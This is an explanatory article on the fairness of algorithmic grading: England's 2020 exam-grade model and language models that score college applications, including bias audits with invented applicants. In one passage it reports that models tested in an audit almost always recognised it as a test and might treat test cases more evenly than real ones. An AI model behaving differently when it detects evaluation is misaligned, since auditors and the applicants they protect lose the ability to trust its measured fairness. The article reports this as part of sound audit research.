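The top-ranked student gets an A, however sure her teachers are that she would have done better, because the predicted share of A*s is below the 2.5% needed to award one. Her strong GCSE results raise two classmates' grades but not her own. Without those results, the class would have had two As instead of three and eight students with a B or better instead of nine, so the students ranked third and ninth would each have been one grade lower.

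She might still get the A* through the national adjustment. Her notional mark would be 594 and the A* boundary starts at 600, so the boards would need to lower it by six marks, which would depend on results at other schools. She would also have had an A* before any adjustment if one of the 60 past students had earned one.

Ofqual rejected models that predicted each student's grade separately, partly because they might amount to profiling. It also decided not to adjust grades for schools whose results were improving. An earlier study had found that only 0.8% of schools beat the national change in GCSE results two years running, so a past trend was a poor guide to the next year. Students at a school that really had improved still received grades based on its earlier, weaker results.

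### The exemption for small classes

A few past students are too weak a basis for a prediction, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size with an average that is pulled toward the smaller of two numbers:

H = 1 ÷ (0.5/students in 2020 + 0.5/students in the past data)

If H was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the distribution of grades. For values in between, the boards mixed the two. For a school that entered the same number of students every year, this meant teachers' grades for groups of up to three, a mixture for groups of four to nine, and the model alone for groups of ten or more. A group included everyone the school entered for a subject, so a large college could not qualify for teachers' grades by splitting its students into small classes.

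Teachers were generous, and small groups received their teachers' grades in full, so grades rose most in subjects with small groups. In German, 70% of schools had few enough students for this, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points. In psychology, 8% of schools had few enough, and the share rose by 0.5 percentage points.

Ofqual could have kept national results level by lowering grades in larger groups to compensate. It decided against this because students in those groups would have received lower grades than the statistics supported. Those students were still at a disadvantage when competing for university places with students from small groups.

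### How accurate were the predictions?

Ofqual tested the model by using earlier data to predict the 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with the real grades. At schools with at least ten students in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A levels. GCSEs have more grades, and 12 of 22 subjects passed the same 90% mark, with English language, English literature and mathematics reaching 99%.

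Coming within one grade is fairly easy. Giving everyone a B would have achieved it for 68% of A-level grades in 2019, because that share were an A, B or C. A student can also lose a university place over a single grade. On the stricter measure of exact matches, Ofqual found accuracy in a range similar to the chance that an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's.

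Ofqual's test on 2019 data made the model look more accurate than it would be in real use. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, whose predictions in earlier research had correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 with real grades. Teachers would have ranked some students wrongly, and the published accuracy figures do not include this error.

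### What the equality analysis compared

Before choosing the model, Ofqual checked whether the model's errors for 2019 were related to the makeup of each school, including gender, ethnicity, special educational needs and poverty. It judged the effects very small. In GCSE English language, for example, each additional percentage point of girls was associated with an underprediction of 0.08 percentage points in the share of students reaching grade 4. Few schools are far from the average share of girls, but a girls' school is about 52 points above it. If the relationship held that far, the model would underpredict the share of students reaching grade 4 at a girls' school by about 4 points.

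Ofqual then compared the calculated A-level grades with actual results from 2018 and 2019. The analysis covered 30 subjects and 471,229 grades from 2020, and included only schools that had entered students for the same subject in all three years. The table shows the gaps in the share of grades at A or above, calculated from Ofqual's figures. It groups students into thirds by how deprived their neighborhood is, and by whether they qualify for free school meals because of low family income.

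| Gap in points | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, calculated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| White minus Black students | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| English minus another first language | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Least minus most deprived neighborhoods | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Not eligible minus eligible for free school meals | 6.7 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| No special needs minus special needs without a formal statement | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

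Ofqual called the results for these groups very similar to those of earlier years, apart from a very small drop in top grades for students with special needs. That is a fair description of the results by ethnicity and language. The evidence on poverty is mixed, since the gap shrank when poverty was measured by neighborhood but grew when it was measured by free school meals.

The increase in women's lead over men deserved more attention. At grade C or above, the lead grew from 4.3 to 5.9 percentage points in a year, although women's average GCSE results had fallen slightly and men's had improved. Teachers may have ranked women higher than exams would have, or exams may understate what women know. The gap had also grown between 2018 and 2019, so part of the increase may be ordinary variation.

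### The gap between types of school

The calculated grade was lower than the teachers' grade for about 281,000 A-level grades (39%) and higher for about 2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. FE News (2021) reported a later finding that 10% of candidates had calculated grades three or more grades below their teachers' grades. That figure presumably adds up each candidate's reductions across subjects, because only 0.2% of individual A-level grades were lowered by that much.

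Results still rose at every type of school compared with 2019, but by very different amounts:

| Type of school | A or above, 2018 | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change from 2019, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
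| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
| Other | 23.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |

The changes ranged over 4.4 points in 2020, compared with 2.7 points in 2019 (from −1.9 to +0.8), although Ofqual likened the 2020 differences to those of a typical year.

The size of the private schools' apparent advantage depends on the measure. In relative terms, their share of top grades grew by 11% from its 2019 level, and the comprehensives' share grew by 10%. At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more. The colleges did badly on every measure, and their top grades increased by only 1.5% relative to 2019.

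The small-class exemption can explain this pattern without any rule that mentions private schools. Private schools tend to enter few students per subject, while colleges often enter dozens, so the number of students entered was in effect a proxy for the type of school. Nationally, the share of grades at A or above was 12.5 percentage points higher in teachers' grades than in the 2019 results. If teachers were equally generous everywhere, schools whose results depended 38% on teachers' grades would gain 4.7 points, and schools where the figure was 2% would gain 0.3.

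### Why comparisons by background missed it

Comparing students by background makes this difference look smaller, because each group attends a mixture of schools. Suppose private schools teach 20% of students from the least deprived neighborhoods and 5% of those from the most deprived. If top grades rise by 4.7 points at private schools and 1.5 points elsewhere, they rise by 2.1 points for the least deprived group and 1.7 for the most deprived. The gap grows by only about half a point, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

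Missing data further weakened the comparison. Ofqual did not know the ethnicity or family circumstances of the students who received about 16% of the grades. Only 28.7% of these grades were A or above, so private-school students were probably a minority of this group, and its results cannot be used as a substitute for theirs.

Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) also compared how far the model lowered teachers' grades for richer and poorer students. The reductions were larger for richer students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. This counts against the claim that the model took top grades mainly from poorer students. But it is another comparison by background, so it too could miss an advantage for small groups.

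An auditor who had read the model's rules would have known to compare small entries with large ones, because the size of an entry determined whose judgment counted. Entry size is not on the usual list of protected attributes. Ofqual published the figures needed to see the problem, but in the chapter on overall results rather than in the equality analysis.

### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

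Ofqual had good reasons not to accept every teacher's prediction. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a good day, though some students have a bad day. Schools also differed in how generous they were, so without an adjustment, a student at a cautious school could lose a university place to an equally good student at a more generous one. Higher grades for everyone in 2020 would also disadvantage students from 2019 and 2021 competing for the same courses and jobs.

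Teachers' predictions can also favour some groups over others. The research that Ofqual reviewed found mostly small and inconsistent effects of gender, ethnicity and special needs. Teachers tended to overpredict the grades of disadvantaged students in general, but less so among high achievers. The model could correct for generous predictions across a whole school, but it kept the teachers' ranking of students, so it could not correct a bias against particular students within a class.

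### The return to teachers' grades

Ofqual, the regulator, changed its policy on August 17, according to a notice on its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). The public lacked confidence in the calculated grades, according to its *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), so the exam boards issued new results based on the teachers' grades. Students whose calculated grade was higher kept it, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Class size no longer determined whether a student got the teachers' grade, but at least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or above.

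Later official reviews found little change in the gaps between groups. *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) examined the teachers' grades, the calculated grades and the final grades. According to *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (Education Business, 2020), the calculated grades would have matched past relationships between background and results more closely, but the differences were small.

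*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) looked at the teachers' grades in more detail. According to TeachingTimes (2021), these were about half a grade higher on average than results in earlier years, while most relationships between grades and the characteristics of students and schools remained stable. The reviews suggest that teachers did not greatly favor any of the groups studied. But Ofqual published them, so they are not an independent assessment of its decisions.

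### Past gaps as a benchmark

All these reviews compare the gaps in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. This is a sensible way to test whether a new procedure has changed the pattern of results, but it cannot show that the earlier pattern was fair. Ofqual attributed the existing gaps largely to differences in social and educational opportunity, and said the model should neither widen nor narrow them. It also considered adjusting grades by ethnicity, gender or poverty to reproduce past gaps, but rejected this because it would have moved students up or down their teachers' rankings because of group membership.

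Comparing its results with past gaps was a lenient test of this model. The model started from each school's earlier results, so most differences between schools carried over automatically. If a school with many poor students had taught its 2020 class far better than earlier ones, the students' grades would not have reflected the improvement, and the gaps would still have looked normal compared with past years.

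Stable averages also don't show whether the right individuals got the grades. Suppose 25 of 100 students in one group and 20 of 100 in another deserve an A. A lottery that gave 25 As to the first group and 20 to the second would preserve the gap and pass an equality analysis based on group averages. But on average it would deny an A to about 19 of the 25 deserving students in the first group and 16 of the 20 in the second.

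The 2019 test data could have shown which students the model misgraded. In A-level biology, its predictions were less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual said this did not indicate a disadvantage, because the predictions were not too high or too low on average. But if a school's A* student is given an A and its C student a B, the two errors cancel out in the average. An auditor could detect this by taking all students who earned an A* in 2019 and comparing how often the model would have given that grade to those whose schools had no A*s in the previous three years and to the rest. This compares true positive rates, with the school's past record in place of a protected attribute.

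## Language models that read applications: Virginia Tech and a test with invented applicants

England's exam regulator published its model's rules, its accuracy figures and an equality analysis. Virginia Tech, a large public university, has published much less about the language model that has scored its applicants' essays since the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Applicants write four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and the model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* describe the model's role as confirming the human reader's score and add that staff make all admissions decisions.

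The university wanted to save time because it received a record 57,622 applications for fall 2025, and human readers take about two minutes per essay. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, estimated that the model would save at least 8,000 hours (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). Reading every essay once at that pace takes about 7,700 hours, so the estimate seems to leave out the extra readings that disagreements require.

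Virginia Tech announced that its researchers had "rigorously tested" the model for accuracy and fairness and would monitor it closely. According to the description of an April 2026 conference session in *Admissions in the Age of AI*, pairing a human with the model "ensures consistency and fairness" (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026). Neither statement gives a result, a measure or the groups compared, and no fairness test results appear to be public.

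### What a disagreement check can catch

The university also presents the two-point limit as a safeguard for fairness. The check responds only to the difference between two scores for the same essay:

human score − model score = (human bias − model bias) + (human error − model error)

Bias here is the average amount by which a reader scores a group too high or too low, and error is the random part of the reader's mistakes, which varies from essay to essay. If a tired reader gives 5 points to an essay that deserves 9, the model is unlikely to make the same mistake, so a second person will probably read the essay. But if the reader and the model both score a group two points too low, their scores differ no more than usual.

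The table shows how often the check would trigger a second human reading, assuming the reader's and the model's random errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point.

| Bias against a group | Essays that get a second human reading |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Human and model both score 2 points too low | 16% |
| Model alone scores 1 point too low | 26% |
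| Model alone scores 2 points too low | 50% |

Under the same assumptions, the old four-point limit would have sent only about 0.5% of essays to another reader. The new limit therefore catches much more random error but is no better at finding a shared bias.

Espinoza told Gecker that the model had learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If the training also used the scores those essays received, the model would tend to reproduce scoring habits that many past readers shared, as the program at St George's did.

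A bias in the model alone can also do harm, even if only the human score counts. In the third row of the table, the human score is more than two points above the model's for 24% of the group's essays and more than two points below it for only 2%. Second readers would therefore mostly see essays that the first reader had scored generously, while most of those scored harshly would keep their low scores. If the second reader's score replaces the first, the group's average falls by about 0.2 points, even though no human reader is biased.

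Virginia Tech could look for this problem by comparing the average difference between human and model scores across groups. To find a bias that the readers and the model share, it would need other evidence, such as a correspondence test of both.

### Scoring personal qualities

Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads Virginia Tech's research team, also co-wrote an earlier study that did publish its checks by group, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used 309,594 applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven qualities each one showed, including leadership, perseverance and a wish to help others. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model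 that is tiny by today's standards, to reproduce the ratings.

The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the research assistants' ratings and 0.62 with the admissions officers'. The officers' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with one another. A model can match raters better than they match one another because training tends to average out the raters' individual errors, though not any bias they share.

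Lira and colleagues checked whether the models agreed with the human raters equally well across gender, race, parental education and other traits. The average correlation between the models' ratings and the research assistants' was 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men. Across all the traits, agreement differed significantly between groups in 13% of the comparisons using research assistants' ratings and 9% of those using officers' ratings. The models were more accurate for the disadvantaged group in about half of these cases.

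Correlations, like ABROCA, cannot detect a penalty that applies equally to everyone in a group, but the researchers also compared average scores. In the 306,463 applications that nobody had rated by hand, the gaps between groups averaged about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardized test scores. In the rated essays, women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men on wanting to help others, and the human raters had given them about the same advantage.

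The scores were fairly even across groups but predicted little. About 78% of the students graduated within six years. The seven scores together predicted who would graduate in that time with an AUC of 56% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The model also mistakenly gave a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter a very high score for wanting to help others.

### Family income in the essays

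Longer essays can reveal a lot about an applicant's background. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, analyzed 238,892 essays from about 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. They used software to sort the essays' words into 70 topics and to measure features of style, such as punctuation and word length. They calculated how much of the variation in self-reported family income the topics and the style features could each explain.

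| Information | Share of income variation explained |
|---|---|
| Essay topics | 16% |
| Writing style | 13% |
| SAT scores | 12% |

Applicants from richer families wrote more about human nature and questions in science, while those from poorer ones wrote more about tutoring and managing their time. An earlier paper, *AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2020), used only the essays of 93,136 Latino applicants to predict their gender and whether their family income was above the median. The best models had F1 scores of 0.79 for gender and 0.74 for income.

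Neither study examined how readers scored the essays. The results show that income could influence a score through the text, but not that it did. Lira and colleagues suggest they found smaller differences partly because personal qualities are spread more evenly across groups than topics and vocabulary are. If so, a model that scores essays for evidence of leadership would be less likely to favor rich applicants than one that gives a single score for quality.

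All these essays predate ChatGPT, and applicants' writing has probably changed since. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) addresses the concern that students from different backgrounds may benefit unequally from using language models for their essays. Another study by Alvero's team found that AI-generated admissions essays most resemble those of male applicants from privileged backgrounds, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*. As more applicants use these tools, style may become a weaker sign of income.

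Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) tested AI systems on students' coursework and exam answers and found that the systems gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, features that often had little to do with academic standards. In the California essays, longer words tended to go with higher SAT scores and higher incomes. A model that scores essays this way could therefore favor richer applicants even without information about their families.

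Overall accuracy can hide such effects. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a model on essays from the TOEFL English exam and found that its scoring errors differed consistently by the writer's first language. This pattern could reflect real differences in proficiency or a bias in the model. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that language models and an older scoring system both departed from human scores for students learning English. The gaps were larger overall in the older system.

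*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) proposes estimating a model's systematic errors from a small set of essays that people have scored, then correcting for them. This would bring the model's scores closer to those of human readers, but it would also copy any bias in the human scores.

### A test with 30,000 invented applicants

Colleges rarely let outsiders study real applications, so some auditors invent them. For *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues created 30,000 profiles and asked four language models whether to admit each applicant. They first drew a family income for each profile, then generated nine other details. Five describe achievement: high school grades, SAT score, and numbers of activities, leadership roles and awards. The other four are clues to family background: type of high school, ZIP code, first-generation status, and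 eligibility for a low-income fee waiver.

The researchers used published statistics to make the profiles realistic. For example, they made SAT scores correlate with income at about 0.4 and grades at about 0.15. They also combined the measures of achievement into an index and divided applicants into fifths by index score.

Each prompt told a model that it was on the admissions committee at one of 60 real US colleges. Half the prompts gave the college's exact acceptance rate, and half gave only a range. The models had to reply with only "admit" or "reject". Each model received 600,000 of these prompts in each version, for a total of 4.8 million. In another 240,000 prompts, the models had to write a short explanation before the decision.

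The table gives odds ratios from a regression that compares applicants in the same fifth for achievement and adjusts for the other background details and the college's selectivity. The regression uses the prompts without exact acceptance rates. Llama 3.1, the fourth model, is left out because it rejected almost everyone unless it had to explain its decision.

| | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
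| First-generation student, decision only | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 |
| First-generation student, with explanation | 1.38 | 3.54 | 7.22 |
| Fee waiver, decision only | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| Fee waiver, with explanation | 3.67 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| One fifth higher in achievement, decision only | 2.73 | 2.94 | 2.45 |
| One fifth higher in achievement, with explanation | 2.74 | 1.58 | 2.08 |

All three models favored disadvantaged applicants, but by different amounts. For an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance of admission, being a first-generation student raised that chance to 17% with Gemma, 39% with Mistral and 53% with Qwen. With Qwen, this had the same effect as moving up 2.6 quintiles in achievement.

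The less direct clues had small effects in the opposite direction. Applicants from richer ZIP codes had slightly better odds, and those from public high schools had slightly worse odds when the models gave only a decision. The models apparently responded mainly to explicit statements of disadvantage.

### Did explanations strengthen the preference?

The odds ratios reported by Nghiem and colleagues show that explanations had mixed effects on the models' preference for disadvantaged applicants, although they conclude in their summary that explanations amplified it. The advantage for first-generation students shrank in all three models, while the advantage for applicants with a fee waiver grew in two. For a first-generation applicant with a fee waiver, the combined odds ratio rose from 4.3 to 5.1 with Gemma but fell from 11.7 to 6.0 with Mistral and from 19.2 to 15.2 with Qwen.

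Mistral's preference did grow relative to the weight it gave achievement, because that weight fell even more sharply. Being a first-generation student was worth 1.6 fifths of achievement when Mistral gave only a decision and 2.8 fifths when it also gave an explanation. Explanations also reversed many individual decisions, and poorer applicants were generally more likely than richer ones to go from rejection to admission.

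The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label 60,000 of the explanations. About two thirds mentioned first-generation status, but only 5% mentioned anything about the ZIP code. By the published counts, 46% of the explanations for applicants who were not first-generation students cited that as a point against them, which goes beyond giving credit for hardship. Still, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, so auditors can't rely on them as evidence of cause.

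### What invented applicants can show

An auditor who invents the applicants has all the information the model receives, unlike the experts in the Harvard case, who lacked the essays and letters. The auditor can also run a correspondence test by changing a single detail, such as first-generation status.

Nghiem and colleagues compared different profiles within the same fifth for achievement, which is less precise than changing single details. Two applicants in the same fifth can have different grades and test scores, and the richer one will usually have the higher SAT score. The study's odds ratios are therefore approximate, though differences within a fifth are unlikely to explain a ratio as high as 10.

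The results also depend on the prompt. Gemma admitted 74% of applicants to the least selective group of colleges when the prompt gave a range of acceptance rates, and 33% when it gave the exact rate. With the exact rate, Gemma's odds ratio for a fee waiver rose from 2.25 to 4.15, and Qwen's for first-generation students fell from 10.30 to 6.96. An audit with one prompt would give a poor estimate of how the model would behave with another.

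How many decisions a preference changes depends on the mix of profiles. With Mistral's odds ratio of 5.75, first-generation status adds 29 percentage points to a 10% chance of admission but only about 2 points to a 0.5% chance. A college with many borderline applicants would therefore have a larger gap in admission rates than one whose applicants were mostly far below its standard. About 40% of the invented applicants had a fee waiver, compared with roughly 26% of real applicants on the Common App, the shared platform on which the profiles are based.

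The models also judged each profile separately, with no limit on places. Mistral admitted over 40% of applicants even to the most selective colleges, which actually admit less than 15%. If a college ranked applicants by a model's scores and filled a fixed number of places, each applicant who got in because of the preference would displace someone else. Invented applicants have no college results, so an auditor cannot calculate true positive rates or check predictions against outcomes.

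### Would newer models behave the same way?

The four models date from 2024 and have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. More recent audits mostly cover other decisions, and their results vary.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. The method can detect at least some bias, because it found biases that the researchers had planted. But the audit indicated group only through names, whereas Nghiem and colleagues' profiles stated the disadvantage openly.

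Vohra and Ravikiran also found two problems that affect other audits. The models favored whichever candidate came first in a list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. The models almost always identified an obvious audit as a test. A model that does this might treat test applicants more evenly than real ones, so a finding of no bias may not hold in actual use.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that could make a test less obvious. The auditor leaves gender and race neutral in the prompt and instead changes how the model represents them internally. The trial tasks include invented university applications. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a college that buys a commercial service may not have.

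Wording can reverse the direction of a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested recruitment models with different job advertisements. Some models favored non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some marked them down when it stressed cultural fit. A college that tells a model to look for students who "fit our community" could have a similar problem, although the study did not test admissions.

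Two studies of education suggest that bias also depends on the information in the prompt. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) collected 243,000 responses from six models. Biases were almost three times smaller when the prompts gave concrete measures of a student's performance instead of vague descriptions. In *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, which used writing by 652 adolescents, two models gave several groups higher scores when the prompt included demographic details. Leaving demographic details out of the prompt may therefore prevent some unintended preferences, but not those that a model bases on the essay itself.

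### Is favoring disadvantaged applicants a bias?

A correspondence test would count any preference for first-generation students as a bias, but most of the colleges in Nghiem and colleagues' sample that reported their criteria say they consider first-generation status. They give much more weight to grades, but a model that ignored first-generation status might still depart from their policies.

One argument for the preference is that a student who earned good grades with little help at home probably has more potential than the grades suggest. The graduation records in Lira and colleagues' study do not support this if success means finishing a degree. Among students with similar test scores, activities and other recorded traits, the odds of graduating were 1.3 times as high for those with two college-educated parents as for those whose parents had no degree. By Cleary's rule, a college that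 wanted only to maximize graduation would give first-generation applicants a small penalty. However, some first-generation students may have left college for lack of money, which is weak evidence about their ability. A college may also favor these applicants to widen opportunity, whatever their predicted graduation rates.

Even a college with that aim should object to a preference whose size it did not choose. Suppose its policy lets first-generation status count for at most one fifth as much as achievement. When the models gave only a decision, Gemma would have stayed within that limit, but Mistral and Qwen would have exceeded it. The college would in effect change its admissions policy whenever it switched models. It could also face legal trouble, since the Justice Department argued in the Duke case that the law school had used first-generation status as a substitute for race.

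Nghiem and colleagues also criticize the models for rejecting strong applicants who had no signs of hardship. This departs from holistic review, in which staff are supposed to weigh each applicant's achievements and circumstances together. An audit should therefore compare the size of a model's preference with the college's written policy and check how the model treats strong applicants outside the favored group.

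### How far colleges use these tools

Nobody has a reliable count of the colleges that use AI to evaluate applicants. Gecker reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses it to produce data on essays and transcripts, and that Stony Brook University was testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. At the California Institute of Technology, a chatbot interviews applicants about research projects they have submitted, and faculty review the video. Georgia Tech's tool for reading transfer students' transcripts replaces data entry, so it carries less risk of bias than a tool that scores essays.

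*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a workflow for an undergraduate research program in which a language model ranks applications and staff review the results. The paper treats human review as essential but leaves a formal fairness audit across groups of applicants for future work.

*The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports a February 2025 survey of people who work in graduate admissions. It found that 73% expected AI to make evaluating candidates easier within two to four years, but 71% disagreed that it would make admissions fairer. Only 23% felt they understood AI bias well enough to act on it. About 125 people answered these questions, and all chose to take part, so the figures may not represent the profession.

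On September 7, 2026, Tim Walberg, chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, to study how colleges use AI in admissions and in awarding their own scholarships. He wrote that some colleges reportedly use AI to make final admissions decisions, or are considering it, while others insist that it only supplements human review.

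Walberg asked the GAO how widely colleges use these tools, how they check that the results are accurate and impartial, and how well they detect applicants' use of AI. For a system like Virginia Tech's, a useful answer to the second question would include the human and model scores by group, how often each group's essays get a second reading, and how much that reading changes the scores.
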